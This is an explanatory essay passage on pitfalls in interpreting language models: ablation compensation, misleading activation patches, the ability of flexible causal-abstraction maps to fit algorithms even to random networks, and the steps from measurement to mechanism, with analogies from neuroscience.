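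Removing a component can underestimate its importance, as it does for A and B. Hu and colleagues cite work in which later parts of a language model partly compensated for the removal of attention heads, to a degree that varied with the input. Similar compensation may explain why changing the activation at a line break left the rhyme intact in two models.

Interventions can also make a component look more important than it is. Hu and colleagues describe how zebra finches immediately sing worse when researchers suddenly silence one brain region. After permanent damage to the same region, however, their singing recovers. The sudden change apparently disrupts other regions that can work without this one. Removing a component from a language model may likewise give later layers activations unlike any they received in training, and the resulting errors need not reflect what the component normally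 does.

### When a patch activates a dormant pathway

Patching uses values from real inputs, but a patch along a single direction can still create a combination of values that never occurs naturally. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network of three hidden units. On every input, units 1 and 3 equal the input and unit 2 is zero. The output is twice unit 2 plus unit 3. Unit 1 therefore doesn't affect the output, and unit 2 could but is always zero.

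| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, with units 1 and 2 patched from input 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 1, patched only along the direction halfway between units 1 and 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The network stores its input in unit 3, but the last patch changes the output exactly as if the researcher had patched that unit. The chosen direction picks up the difference between the inputs from unit 1 and transfers half of it to unit 2, which affects the output. Patching units 1 and 2 completely doesn't change the output, because unit 2 is zero for both inputs.

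The same thing can happen in a language model. Makelov and colleagues studied sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that in their results, patching one misleading direction in an MLP reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7 percent, while patching the entire MLP increased it by 8 percent.

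Makelov and colleagues recommend checking a direction by splitting it into a part that can affect later computation and a part that cannot. If the direction is genuine, patching only the first part should have a similar effect. In the small network, patching the first part means patching unit 2 alone, which has no effect. Checking whether the new activation is unusually large would not be enough. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that a patch along one direction is never longer than the full difference between the two activations, so the result can still be a normal size.

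Wu and colleagues, who included one of Makelov's coauthors, replied that effects of this kind can still be meaningful. If a network spreads information over many units, a useful direction may include some that have no effect on their own. Patching a direction that Makelov and colleagues considered genuine also had a larger effect than patching the whole activation. A larger effect from the part than from the whole is therefore worth investigating, but it doesn't prove the result false.

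### Fitting an algorithm to a random network

A more ambitious use of patching is to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Suppose a network receives two pairs of objects and has to output "true" only if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A researcher might propose that it first computes whether each pair matches and then compares the two results.

To test this, the researcher runs the network on one input and replaces the value of the part that supposedly represents "the first pair is equal" with its value from another input. If the hypothesis is right, the network's output should match the algorithm's output after the same replacement. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of tests in which the two outputs match. Researchers call the general approach causal abstraction.

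A network rarely stores such an intermediate answer in separate neurons, so researchers train a reversible map φ to find it. They apply φ to both activations, swap some of the resulting numbers, and apply the inverse of φ to return to an ordinary activation. The map is usually linear, often a rotation.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without this restriction, under fairly mild conditions, for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, some map makes the two match perfectly. The main conditions are that no layer loses information about the input and that each layer's activations can produce every possible output.

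In experiments, flexible maps could match algorithms even to networks that cannot do the task. Accuracy exceeded 80 percent for a small random network on a pair-comparison task, versus about 50 percent for guessing. Accuracy reached 100 percent for random Pythia models on sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi.

This is possible because a random network's activations still contain the whole sentence. A sufficiently flexible map can compute the answer from them and then choose an activation that makes the network produce it. The algorithm is then in the map instead of the network, much as a powerful decoder can do the work of recognizing objects when given only activity from the retina.

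The map worked on new sentences, but its accuracy was low when Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing. It had apparently memorized how to handle particular names. An ordinary held-out test would not have exposed this problem, and shuffled splits hid a similar weakness in the brain studies.

Linear maps gave more sensible results. In Pythia-410M, their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, which began to develop after about 3,000 training steps. But their accuracy sometimes exceeded the model's, so even a linear map may perform part of the task itself. *Parasite Features* (2026) found that some linear maps can connect unrelated features to imitate the variable a researcher is looking for, for example by making the subject's gender control whether the verb is singular or plural.

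### The defense of causal methods

Geiger and colleagues, who helped develop causal abstraction, accept the proof but draw a different conclusion. They argue that a network can implement an algorithm in a minimal sense even if the map is very complicated, because the map still lets a researcher control the network. They add that such a map may not be a good explanation, because a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs. A map that has little to do with how the network normally works is unlikely to help with that.

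They cite a study by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict a model's behavior on changed versions of a task. For example, a model that can tell whether a price in Canadian dollars lies between two numbers should still be able to do so when the price is in Turkish lira. If the variable from the original task takes the right value for the new prices, the model is likely to answer correctly.

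This is a good reply, and the failure on unfamiliar names supports it, since predicting new cases would have exposed the false match. But it also means that high interchange intervention accuracy is not enough. Researchers should at least repeat the search on a random network and test the map on inputs with new words. Restricting the map to linear functions also helps, although Sutter and colleagues admit they cannot formally justify the restriction. They compare the problem to the earlier, unresolved debate about how flexible a probe should be.

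Other defenders believe that a network carries out one particular algorithm and that the goal is to discover it. Méloux and colleagues reply that this makes identifiability more important, because researchers need evidence that distinguishes the true algorithm from the alternatives. They don't regard the problem as hopeless. Swapping values between inputs can distinguish explanations that removal cannot, as with A and B, and researchers can keep adding new kinds of tests.

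### From a measurement to a mechanism

Hu and colleagues set out what researchers need to establish to get from a measurement to a mechanism. Every step depends on the method of measurement, so researchers should check whether a result changes when they use a different method.

Researchers reading a language model's activations first have to choose what to study, such as a neuron, a direction or a circuit, and treat that choice as a hypothesis. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, researchers could still decode information about a task after excluding every neuron that responded selectively to it. If they had studied only the selective neurons, they would have missed how widely the information was spread.

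The next step is to show that the system uses the information, which usually requires an intervention. But a component can affect behavior without having the role a researcher has in mind. If removing an attention head makes a model confuse "is" and "are", the head might compute the subject's number, copy it to the verb's position, or do neither, and removing it might just disrupt later layers. If the head only copies the number, removing it should leave the information intact at the subject but reduce it at the verb. If removing it disrupts later layers in general, the model should also make unrelated mistakes.

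Researchers then have to find out how the components depend on one another. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, activity in both halves of a motor area predicted the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. Either half could apparently maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Silencing only one half would not have shown where the recovery came from.

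Finally, researchers should test which parts of the explanation hold under other conditions and in other models. Hu and colleagues cite studies of language models which found that the algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model size, while the components that carried it out changed. In such cases, an explanation that names particular attention heads would apply to only one version of a model, and researchers would have to return to the first step and choose a more general description.
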